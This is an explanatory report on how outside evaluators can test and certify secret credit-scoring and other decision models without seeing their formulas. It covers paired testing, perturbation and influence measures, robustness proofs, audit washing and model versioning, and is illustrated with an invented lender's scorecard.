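# Testing and certifying proprietary decision models without exposing their developers to unfair competition

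## What does it mean to certify a model that outsiders may not read?

A decision model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a person, property or portfolio into a score, and the score into a decision or price. Lenders use these models to accept or refuse borrowers, insurers to set premiums, and banks to work out how much capital to hold against losses. Many are proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the formula, code and data secret because competitors could copy them. Regulators, customers and the public still want some assurance that the models are sound and fair. Certification is one way to provide it. An outside body tests a model on terms that protect its secrets, then formally declares that a named version meets stated requirements. Florida, for example, runs such a scheme for the models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses.

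A case that reached the European Union's highest court shows who has a stake in such a model. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract. It relied on an automated assessment of her credit standing by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet was the developer, the organisation that built the model and owns its secrets. The operator was the user, and the customer was the person decided about. (A lender that builds its own scoring model is both developer and user.) When the customer asked how the scoring worked, Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details because it regarded the algorithm as a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

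The dispute arose from a contract worth EUR 10 a month and began without an evaluator, meaning an outside person or body, such as a regulator, an auditor or a researcher, that tests the model. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that, under the ruling, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied to the customer but need not give her the algorithm. If the company pleads business secrecy, the sensitive material can go to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and so in effect serves as the evaluator.

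A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The second condition complicates testing, since a developer who hands over a formula without safeguards may weaken its legal claim to it. Evaluators would like to see more of a model, but developers have the more immediate worry that a competitor may then see it too. In other fields developers can open their machine-learning models to public audits, but in finance, according to *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021), the competitive risk of revealing a private model keeps transparency far lower.

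### A lender's secret scorecard

An invented lender makes the terms easier to follow. It scores each applicant with this formula:

log-odds of repayment = −1 + 0.05 × income − 4 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.6 × late payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the debt-to-income ratio is the share of income that goes on debt payments. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the applicant repays, and the probability of repayment follows from them as 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The lender approves anyone whose log-odds are zero or more, which means a probability of at least one half. (A real lender would want far better than even odds. Zero just keeps the arithmetic short.)

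The first applicant earns 60,000 dollars, has a ratio of 0.40 and has made one late payment. Her log-odds are −1 + 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so her probability of repayment is 0.45, and the lender refuses her.

The lender's secret is only the three inputs, the four numbers in the formula and the cut-off. But the lender may have needed years of loans, some of which went bad, to work out those numbers, and a competitor who got hold of them could use them without having made those loans.

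An evaluator with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) defines the algorithm as a function A that maps a set of possible inputs X to a set of outputs Y. The auditor, like any ordinary user, can only submit some x and record A(x). For the applicant above, x is (60, 0.40, 1), and A(x) is "refused", or −0.2 if the lender returns the score as well. White-box access means that the evaluator can inspect the code, the parameters or the training data. With white-box access to this scorecard, an evaluator could see immediately from the formula that one late payment lowers an applicant's score as much as a 12,000-dollar drop in income.

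Larger models are harder to understand by reading them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) points out that nobody should expect to find a line of code that checks an applicant's race and then discriminates. Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part did, and some ran data through the code to find out. So even an evaluator who is allowed to read everything will often have to run the model, and two kinds of test are common.

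A perturbation test changes one or more inputs in a controlled way and records how the output changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran this kind of test on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name (which signalled gender and origin) and university varied. That made 216 founder profiles, each submitted 25 times, or 5,400 queries for one run of one model. In all 16 runs, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than those from Utah, Sussex or Harbin. The design establishes that the university, and nothing else in the prompt, caused this difference. Facchini does not call the difference unfair, since an investor might have an economic reason for it.

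A stress test runs a model, or a bank's accounts, under severe but plausible conditions. The best-known ones are in banking. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) describes how the US Federal Reserve announces a "severely adverse" scenario each year, a hypothetical path for the economy over the next several quarters, and uses its own models to project every large bank's revenues and losses along that path. Because many conditions change at once, a stress test is better at showing whether the result would still be tolerable in a bad year than at isolating a cause. Computer scientists sometimes use the term more loosely. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) applies the term to collections of test cases that outsiders assemble for someone else's system. Those cases have to be real-world examples, because a tester who could invent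 trick inputs could produce any verdict.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

People were testing secretive decision-makers from outside long before anyone tested software. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces paired testing to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, which sent pairs of testers to estate agents in 1953 and 1954. A Black person or couple asked for a certain type of apartment, and a white tester later made the same request at the same office. The committee counted any difference in treatment as discrimination, so it didn't need to know what rules the agents followed or what they privately thought. It found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms.

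Researchers later did this on a larger scale. In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, shopped for housing in 40 metropolitan areas. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), a report from the US housing department (HUD), calls this the first formally reported nationwide study. Other researchers replaced the testers with letters and, later, e-mails. The earliest such correspondence study that Oh and Yinger could find dates from 1970 and concerned jobs in Britain. Letters reveal less about how people treat each other face to face, but they have a statistical advantage because a researcher can assign names to them at random, which is impossible with a tester's race.

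A firm may apply one policy to everybody and still put a minority at a disadvantage without any business need. Paired tests cannot detect this, as the National Academies' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* explains, because both testers get the same treatment. This limit matters a great deal for scorecards, which apply the same rules to every applicant. Two applicants with an income of 60, a ratio of 0.40 and one late payment both score −0.2, whatever their race. The invented lender would pass every paired test on race, even if it refused one group far more often because that group had lower incomes.

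Sandvig and colleagues applied the audit study to algorithms in 2014. Their opening case is SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. American's staff practised what they called "screen science", arranging the search results so that the airline's own flights came up first. The airline's president told Congress that this was the competitive reason for having the system. In response, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required in 1984 that the ranking criteria and the weight of each be disclosed to anyone who asked.

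Sandvig and colleagues doubted that internet companies would disclose so much unless forced to, and worried that spammers would profit if the companies did. They set out five ways to audit a platform. A researcher could read the code, ask users what the platform shows them, send automated queries, write programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because it was the least likely to break the US statute on unauthorised computer access. They also expected more resistance than the housing researchers had met, because a housing study estimated how common discrimination was across a market, while an algorithm audit usually targets one company, which can fight back.

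Their paper also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale that developers deposit their algorithms with trusted experts, who would examine them without making them public. Sandvig and colleagues admired the proposal but thought it unlikely to work, because experts can learn little from code without its data. This objection is weaker for a scorecard with three inputs, and weaker still if the experts may run the deposited model as well as read it.

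Le Merrer and colleagues later sorted black-box audits into two families. A "Bobby" audit checks one precise rule. If a flight site claims to sort by price, the auditor looks for an expensive flight listed above a cheaper one, and a single example proves the violation. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor starts without such a rule, collects many of the model's answers, uses them to build an imitation of the model, and studies the imitation. Developers dislike this because a competitor who did the same would be performing model extraction, the rebuilding of a model from its answers to queries.

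### From an audit to a certificate

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, follows Birhane and colleagues in defining an audit broadly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Such an assessment can end with a list of problems and no verdict.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, whose wording Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, defines attestation as issuing a statement, "based on a decision, that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Gaia-X's *Certification* adds that attestation by a third party counts as certification. When a developer vouches for its own model, the attestation is a declaration. According to a note to the standard, the statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

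*Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) discussed the voluntary certification that EU data protection law encourages. It distinguished certifying the software itself, by its design or its measured outputs, from certifying the whole process or organisation that uses the software to make decisions. For a secret model, the output standard is more attractive because an evaluator can check it without reading the formula. *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) also called for certificates of trustworthiness for systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and suggested that methods from theoretical computer science for letting a weak verifier check a powerful prover could help.

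Edwards and Veale found the precedents discouraging. Privacy seal programs depended on fees from the companies they judged, and a program that punished its members risked losing them to a laxer competitor. One of the largest, TrustE, had a long history of overlooking members' data breaches. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the US–EU arrangement that relied on such seals.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, tried to join the investigation to the decision. In their "criterion audit" an independent auditor checks a system against public criteria, and the audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, on which other people can act. The auditor may test the model directly, or may check the evidence from tests that the company ran itself. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on the second approach, which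 they consider more efficient and, perhaps surprisingly, more independent, because auditors then do not grade their own testing. It also lets the model stay at home. But it leaves the choice of tests largely with the company, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to set the measures themselves. (Lam and colleagues all belong to BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they know the practice and also have an interest in it.)

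The other difficulty is publication. Most algorithm audits disclose neither their results nor their methods, often because the client's confidentiality agreement forbids it. Lam and colleagues ask for public results "at least in some restricted form", enough for a reader to understand whether the system complied. Without such results and a scope that matches the concern, an audit can do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites studies of New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still assess bias incompletely.

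A certificate also has to name a version. Otherwise the developer could change the model after a complaint and deny that the tested version ever misbehaved. Even changes made in good faith can put a certificate out of date. Facchini audited four language models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same dated name, but the advantage it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. The prompts were byte-identical, so they cannot explain the shift. The cause is unknown, and the 2025 records do not include the served model's own identifier, so this is good evidence that a result can go out of date but weaker evidence about why. New York accepts a bias audit as evidence for up to a year, about the same length of time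 as between Facchini's two tests.

A lender that runs its own scorecard is in a better position, since nobody else can alter the formula. Continuous learning makes the problem worse. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, reports that TikTok's auditors could not determine whether changes to its recommender system had worked properly throughout the audit period, because the system retrains continuously on new data. An expiry date alone does not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds.

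For the invented lender, a certificate would show that the scorecard, as it stood on a given day, met published requirements when used for one type of loan. The certificate could leave out every weight in the formula. It would lapse after a year, or earlier if the lender changed a weight, an input or the cut-off.

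## What can an evaluator learn by changing a model's inputs?

The invented lender refused an applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one late payment. An evaluator who can't see the formula can still change something in her application and resubmit it. Methods range from changing one number by hand to proving a claim about every change within a bound. More ambitious methods need realistic data about applicants, and the most ambitious usually need the model's weights.

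### One input at a time

The simplest perturbation test holds everything else still. If f(x) is the score for application x, the effect of changing input j by an amount d is

effect of j = f(x with d added to input j) − f(x)

Lowering the refused applicant's ratio from 0.40 to 0.35 raises her log-odds from −0.2 to the cut-off of 0, so the lender approves her. Removing the late payment instead raises them well above the cut-off, so she is also approved.

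| Application submitted | Income (thousands) | Ratio | Late payments | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.45 | refused |
| Lower ratio | 60 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | approved |
| No late payment | 60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | approved |
| Lower income only | 54 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.38 | refused |
| Lower income, same debts | 54 | 0.444 | 1 | −0.68 | 0.34 | refused |

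If an evaluator changes only one input and the decision changes, the evaluator knows that input caused the new decision. Florida's sensitivity forms for hurricane models use the same idea. In a linear scorecard, changing an input has the same effect for every applicant, so an evaluator can describe the whole model after a few queries, whose results would also be useful to a competitor. When a model's inputs interact, the evaluator may learn little about the next applicant from the effect on this one.

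The last two rows of the table show how changing one input alone can mislead. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how a 10% pay cut would affect her probability. Changing only her income gives 0.38. But she would still pay 24,000 dollars a year on her debts, so the share of her income that goes to debt would rise to 0.444 of the new 54,000 dollars. With both inputs changed, the probability is 0.34, so changing income alone missed more than a third of the fall.

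The first test described a possible applicant, one who earns 54,000 dollars and pays 21,600 on debts, but not this applicant after a pay cut. Before changing an input, the evaluator has to work out what else would change with it. Querying the model can't reveal this, because it is a fact about applicants rather than the model.

Some altered applications describe applicants who could not exist. If the lender's form also asked for yearly debt payments, an altered application could state an income of 54,000, payments of 24,000 and a ratio of 0.40, when the true ratio of those figures is about 0.44. The scorecard would still produce a score. A more flexible model was trained on no loans of this kind, so its output for them is close to arbitrary. An evaluator who counts such cases could fail a sound model over outputs that no real application would produce, or pass a model that does badly on real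 applications because good results on impossible ones raise its average.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

The evaluator can also fix the result and search for the input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on machine-learning security, write the problem in this general form:

find the x′ in S that minimises ‖x − x′‖, subject to the decision at x′ differing from the decision at x

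Here ‖x − x′‖ is a distance between two applications, and S is the set of applications the evaluator allows. A refused applicant can use the solution as advice on what to change, but a dishonest applicant can also use it to find the smallest lie that would get the application approved.

The advice depends heavily on how the evaluator measures distance. With straight-line distance in raw units, the smallest change for the refused applicant lowers her ratio by 0.049, adds 61 cents to her income and removes 0.007 of a late payment. The change is mostly in the ratio because one unit of the ratio is more than most people's entire debt burden, while one unit of income is only a thousand dollars. If the evaluator instead measures each input in standard deviations, and these are 20,000 dollars for income, 0.10 for the ratio and one late payment, the smallest change is mostly in income. It adds about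 2,600 dollars, lowers the ratio by 0.005 and removes 0.08 of a late payment, for a total length of 0.16 standard deviations. Late payments come in whole numbers, so S should contain only whole numbers of them, or perhaps rule out changes to the past altogether.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) restrict S to inputs that applicants can alter. They used four kinds of perturbation to test a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. Two follow the model's gradient, the slope of its error with respect to each input. A third finds the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, corrupts values without using knowledge of the model.

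Niewzwaag and colleagues also tried to defend the model by training it on perturbed examples. This worked well against the perturbation used in training and helped against other gradient-based perturbations, but it helped only weakly against noise. A certification scheme that publishes a single perturbation test therefore gives developers a reason to train for that test, which they could pass with a model that is fragile in other ways. Training on a mixture of perturbations gave the most balanced protection, and the researchers recommend that lenders test against several attacks.

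Exact gradients normally require white-box access, but an evaluator who sees scores can estimate them by changing each input slightly and dividing the change in score by the change in input. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) does this for models built from decision trees, changing each input by one ten-thousandth. That seems too small, because a tree's output moves in jumps and most changes of that size will not affect the score. Gradients are even harder to estimate if the lender returns only "approved" or "refused".

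### Replacing an input with random draws

So far the question has been about one applicant. A regulator more often wants to know how much an input matters across everyone who applies. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a measure for this in 2016. The evaluator first picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women whom the model approves, and computes it on a file of real applicants. Next, the evaluator replaces each applicant's value of input i with a random draw from the values in the population, leaves the other inputs alone, and runs the model again. The influence of i is the difference:

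ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

X stands for the real applicants, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same people with their value for input i replaced by a random value Uᵢ. For a single person, a version of the measure gives the probability that this replacement changes the decision about her. The refused applicant would be approved with a ratio of 0.20 or 0.30, but not with 0.40 or 0.50. If those four ratios were equally common, the influence of the ratio on her refusal would be one half.

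The paper's example is a removal company that uses software to choose its workers. The software accepts 20% of women. Randomising the gender entry does not change that figure, but randomising the entry for lifting strength raises it by 20%. So the software is using strength, even though its decisions correlate with gender. This matters legally because the company could argue that the job requires strength.

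Datta and colleagues trained models on census data to predict whether a person has a high income, once with gender among the inputs and once without. Removing gender from a logistic regression barely changed the correlation between gender and the model's output (from 0.218 to 0.215), but it reduced the influence of gender from 0.036 to exactly 0. A regulator can tell these two models apart by submitting altered inputs, but can't easily do so from a list of past decisions alone.

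Single replacements often show nothing, though. For more than half of the 19,537 people in one of their tests, changing any one input had no effect on the outcome. Datta and colleagues explain this with a model that accepts only people who are both old and rich. A young, poor person stays rejected if only age changes or only income changes, yet it would be silly to conclude that neither matters. Their answer is to replace sets of inputs together, with values drawn jointly, which also keeps the replaced inputs consistent with each other. The extra influence of input i, once the evaluator has already replaced the set S, is

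ι(i, S) = ι(S with i added) − ι(S)

Averaging this over every order in which the inputs could join the set gives the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide earnings among partners and to measure voting power. If half the population is old, half is rich, and the two traits are independent, replacing both inputs changes the young, poor person's result a quarter of the time. Age and income each have a Shapley value of one eighth.

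The same measure can identify which inputs cause a gap between groups. In the income model, marital status contributed more than sex did to the gap between men and women. In another model, which predicted arrests from survey data, drug history correlated with race, but using it made the racial gap smaller. A developer who deletes every input that correlates with race could therefore widen the racial gap.

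The procedure requires no more than black-box access to the model, but it does need a realistic file of applicants. Even with such a file, replacing one input at random can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone who has never married but whose relationship entry says "husband". Datta and colleagues deliberately break the links between inputs to isolate the influence of one, so part of the influence they measure may come from the model's behaviour on such unrealistic applicants.

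### Influence that arrives through other inputs

In a model that does not take race as an input, randomising race has no effect, and its measured influence is zero. That is a correct answer to the question of whether the model reads race. Lenders who practised redlining also left race out of their formulas, but they used the zip code, which in a segregated city is nearly the same information. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, call this indirect influence and measure it with

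II(i) = acc(X, Y, f) − acc(X∖i, Y, f)

where acc is the share of correct predictions, f the model, Y the true outcomes, and X∖i the data after the evaluator has removed what the other inputs reveal about feature i. The idea is that if nobody can predict race from the altered data, then race can no longer affect the model's output by any route, and the accuracy lost is what the information was worth to the model.

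Their test of whether anyone can predict a person's group uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of each group's error rate. With an ordinary error rate, a predictor could do well by always naming the larger group. Guessing between two groups gives a balanced error rate of 0.5. The removal succeeds if every possible predictor has a balanced error rate above a set level.

An evaluator can remove group information from income by ranking the applicants within each group and replacing the values at each rank with their midpoint. For example, if three applicants from group A earn $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and three from group B earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, the lowest earners are both assigned $35,000, the middle earners $50,000 and the highest earners $65,000. With more than two groups, the evaluator uses the median instead. Income can then no longer be used to infer an applicant's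 group, but applicants keep their income rank within each group, and the method changes the values no more than necessary. The evaluator does the same for every other input, then runs the unchanged model on the altered data. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything or show its code.

The evaluator needs to know each person's race, even though the model doesn't use it, and has to decide how to record it. The tutorial slides *Auditing Black Box Models* warn that it matters whether race has two values, white and non-white, or more.

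Adler and colleagues first tried the method on invented data where they knew the right answer. They made 6,000 rows in two equal classes. Input A was the row number, B was twice the row number, C was the negative of the row number, and two more inputs were random and constant. A decision tree learned to separate the classes perfectly with a single split on A. An earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which measures direct influence, correctly showed that scrambling A cut accuracy to 0.50 and scrambling B or C had no effect. The new method gave an accuracy of 0.50 for A and 0.53 for both B and C, because removing the information in B or C also removes it from A. For the constant input, accuracy correctly stayed at 1.0.

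The direct method did worse on a support vector machine, another common type of classifier. Scrambling any one of A, B and C still left an accuracy of 0.87 or 0.88, presumably because the other two carried the same information. The indirect method scored all three at 0.50 (a lower score means more influence). So a direct audit can understate the importance of a fact that the developer has included several times. The same happened with real census data, which records education once in words and once as a number. The direct method scored the two versions at 0.98 and 0.92, while the indirect method scored both at 0.65.

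Results were less clear on German credit data, which class 1,000 people as good or bad risks. The ranking of inputs looked arbitrary, which Adler and colleagues attributed to the models being too inaccurate for a further loss of accuracy to mean much. They then counted how many of each model's original decisions stayed the same after an input was removed, instead of checking decisions against true outcomes. The ranking became fairly consistent, with the credit amount, the status of the checking account and the number of existing credits at the top for all three types of model. This version would suit an outside evaluator, who wouldn't have to wait years to learn which borrowers repaid.

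Across three data sets, the indirect rankings agreed only loosely with those of a direct audit, with a rank correlation of 0.263. The paper calls this a close match, which overstates the agreement. But the method is meant to find what direct audits miss, so a closer match should not be the goal.

The last experiment concerned COMPAS, a proprietary program whose predictions of reoffending help judges with sentencing. Adler and colleagues could not run it, so they used published scores for 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, and a partial set of inputs to train two stand-in models, a decision tree and a support vector machine, to reproduce the scores. Each was right 63% of the time. Removing race lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the support vector machine's by 6. The paper offers the exercise only as a demonstration. Because two equally accurate stand-ins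 can differ this much, neither is good evidence about the original, and an evaluator of a secret model needs to be able to query the model itself.

Even then, a result of zero does not prove that there is no indirect influence. The method alters each input separately, so the altered income and zip code might each carry no information about race but still predict it in combination. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete removal. A large result does not prove discrimination either, because an input that carries information about race may also carry information about repayment. If one group of the invented lender's applicants had lower incomes, an indirect audit would probably detect an influence that paired tests miss, and someone would then have to decide whether using income was justified. Since direct and indirect audits can reach opposite results on the same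 model, a certificate that mentions "influence" has to state which kind the evaluator measured.

### Noise that stays among plausible applicants

Evaluators also want to know whether a model is stable, meaning that trivial differences between applicants don't produce large differences in score. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, set out a way to test this in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They took more care than most over the problem of impossible inputs.

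Their procedure creates K slightly altered copies of each applicant (100 in their experiments), runs them all through the model, and measures how far the predictions stray from the original one:

rPPVᵢ = √( (1/K) × Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² )

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for applicant i and ŷᵢₖ the prediction for the k-th altered copy. The average over all applicants, ArPPV, is the model's score for instability. The change to numeric input j in each copy is

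Δxᵢₖⱼ = εᵢₖⱼ × b × σⱼ

where σⱼ is the input's standard deviation, b is a "budget" such as 5%, and ε is random noise from a normal distribution. The noise has the same correlations as the real data, so inputs that normally rise together also rise together in the copies. A second, "adaptive" version makes the changes smaller where applicants are densely packed and larger where they are sparse.

Other rules keep the copies realistic. Values outside the observed range are reset to its nearest limit, and counts are rounded to whole numbers. A category such as education may change only if the resulting combination occurs in the training data, and preferably to a level with a similar default rate. Prakash R and colleagues advise against changing categories without good reason, because switching from one to another is rarely a small change.

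The invented scorecard shows why the correlations matter. With standard deviations of 20,000 dollars for income and 0.10 for the ratio, and a budget of 5%, the log-odds typically move by 0.054 if the noise in the two inputs is independent and by 0.062 if it has a correlation of −0.5. The movement is larger with correlated noise because a copy with less income then tends to have a higher ratio, and both lower the score. Late payments never change, because the noise is too small to survive rounding. Correlated noise only approximates the effect of the pay cut on the ratio. When one input is a known function of others, as the ratio is of income and debts, the evaluator does better to alter those others and recompute it.

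The Wells Fargo team compared three models on data about credit-card customers in Taiwan. The accuracy measure in the table, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so random guessing scores 0.5. Instability is measured by ArPPV, with a 5% budget on the numeric inputs only.

| Model | AUC on new data | Fall from training data | Instability, correlated noise | Instability, independent noise |
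|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (generalised linear model) | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.422 | 0.378 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.521 | 0.456 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.499 | 0.426 |

Independent noise understated the movement in every model but did not change their order. The adaptive version gave much smaller figures for all of them, between 0.107 and 0.159, and the same order. The order changed when Prakash R and colleagues also altered sex, education and marital status. The neural network relied more on these inputs than the other two models did, and it became the least stable. The ranking of models therefore depends partly on which inputs the evaluator alters, and a developer allowed to choose them could pick inputs that favour its own model.

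They also looked for the source of the trees' instability. They picked out the 10% of customers whose predictions moved most, found the inputs on which these customers differed from everyone else, and altered those inputs one at a time. The main source was the amount of a monthly bill. As it changed, the trees' predicted risk went up and down over short stretches, while the regression's changed smoothly. They still preferred the trees, which were the most accurate and, across all the tests, not much less stable than the other models.

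The score has no natural pass mark for certification. It has no upper limit, and a model that ignored its inputs altogether would get zero, the best possible score. A high score can also come from a steep but sensible response, such as a sharp rise in risk after a missed payment. Prakash R and colleagues recommend the score mainly for comparing models, so an outside body would need a reference model, perhaps a plain regression trained on the same data. The body would also need a sample of that data to calculate the correlations.

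A later scheme in medicine scores how well a model performs on altered data, so a constant model, which ignores its inputs, does badly. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) repeatedly adds noise to data from patients whose outcomes are known, then combines each candidate model's results on the altered sets into one score. However, the evaluator has to know the true outcomes, and the score does not separate instability from inaccuracy.

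### Shifting the whole population

All these tests make small changes to the data of applicants like today's, whereas a stress scenario changes conditions for everyone at once. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023) distinguishes the two, using "robustness" for performance under small noise and "resilience" for performance when the data come from a different distribution.

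A model can give stable answers and still become inaccurate when economic conditions change. In a recession many applicants' incomes fall, and the evaluator can imitate that by lowering every income in the file by 10% and recomputing the ratios. But people with the same income, ratio and payment record may also become less likely to repay, because more of them are about to lose their jobs. The invented scorecard has no input for the state of the economy, so it gives the refused applicant a probability of 0.45 in good years and bad, which would be too optimistic in a recession. Querying the model cannot reveal this error, because finding it requires comparing the model's answers with what borrowers later do.

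*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) says that the consumer-credit models in supervisors' stress tests include economic conditions among their inputs. Muller, Botha and Beyers (2026) go further in *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk* and simulate the loan book itself, including new lending. They randomly generate each loan's payment history, change the loan parameters to represent stress, and repeat the process to get a range of default and loss rates for the whole portfolio.

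Baviskar tested whether models become more sensitive to small perturbations in bad times by dividing data into calm and stressed periods, based on stock market volatility, and applying the same gradient-based attack in both. The attack reduced AUC 1.97 times as much in the stressed periods. There are two reasons for caution. The study trained a separate model for each period, so it doesn't show how a single model's sensitivity changes with conditions. Both models also had an AUC of about 1.0 before the attack, which is close to perfect prediction. The Wells Fargo team's best model reached 0.778, and such a high score for a credit model suggests that the data included information that revealed the outcome.

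### Proving that no small change matters

An evaluator who has tried a thousand small changes knows what happened in a thousand cases. Certified robustness replaces the trials with a proof that no change within a set bound alters the decision. (The field calls the result a certificate, but it covers one input to a model, whereas a regulator's certificate covers the model.) In Cullen and colleagues' notation, the proof establishes a radius r smaller than

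r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : x′ in S, F(x′) ≠ F(x) }

where F gives the decision and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. So r* is the distance to the nearest application with a different result, and the proof shows that this distance is more than r.

For the scorecard, the proof takes one line. If the refused applicant's income can vary by up to 1,000 dollars and her ratio by up to 0.01, the best case adds 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 to her log-odds. That leaves them at −0.11, so the refusal stands for every application within those limits. The calculation uses the lender's secret weights, 0.05 and 4. An evaluator with black-box access could submit the best case, an income of 61,000 dollars and a ratio of 0.39, and see a refusal. This would also be a proof if the evaluator knew that more income and less debt always help. Queries can't establish that, because the program might, for example, approve anyone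 who earns exactly 60,370 dollars.

For a neural network, evaluators usually get a strict proof by interval bound propagation. The evaluator enters a range for each input instead of a single number, calculates the ranges of values the first layer could produce, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If every value in the final range gives the same decision, the proof is complete. This requires the weights of every layer, and therefore white-box access, unless the developer does the calculation and proves the result cryptographically. The method also takes a lot of computing and usually requires a special way of training the model, and the bounds become approximate for large models.

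One technique, randomized smoothing, makes do with outputs. The evaluator adds normal noise of size σ to the application many times over and takes a vote among the decisions. If p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning decision's share of the vote and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, the certified radius is

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With noise of a tenth of a standard deviation in each input, the scorecard refuses about 95% of the noisy copies of the applicant's form. That gives a radius of about 0.16 standard deviations, the same as the distance to the cut-off found earlier by using the formula. The guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong, because it rests on a sample. More importantly, it applies to the vote and not to the original model. A lender who wanted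 the benefit would have to decide real applications by adding noise and voting, which would be an odd thing to explain to somebody who has just lost a mortgage.

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a valid proof of this kind does not make a model secure. It shows how far an input is from a different decision, but not whether the current decision is right. A model that refused everybody would get an unlimited radius for every applicant. An applicant who was approved because she lied about her income can receive a certificate as easily as an honest one. The bound also depends on how distance is measured, so it may not cover an attacker who makes a different kind of change. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, and they use the phrase "security theater". To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they answer that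 this is true only if people understand how limited the protection is.

Their argument is convincing for fraud, because a liar can choose how big a lie to tell. It is weaker against a more modest use, showing that rounding errors and small mistakes on a form don't decide who gets a loan. Even for that use, a scheme could not require a certified decision for every applicant, because any model with a cut-off has some applicants right beside it. On the invented scorecard, another 200 dollars of income would change the decision for someone with log-odds of −0.01. The evaluator could instead report the share of test applicants whose decisions stay the same within the bound. Publishing each applicant's radius would be unwise, because an attacker can use the radii to narrow the search for inputs that flip a decision, as Cullen and colleagues point out.

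## How many test queries does a certificate need, and what can queries never show?

A certificate might report the gap between two groups' approval rates, or the share of applicants whose decisions survive small changes to their forms. The evaluator estimates either figure from a sample of applications and draws a conclusion about everyone who applies, so a certification scheme must specify how large the sample should be. The required size is simple to calculate and often practical. The harder problems are failures too rare to appear in a sample, and developers who treat the evaluator's applications differently from everyone else's.

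### Why query access is the minimum

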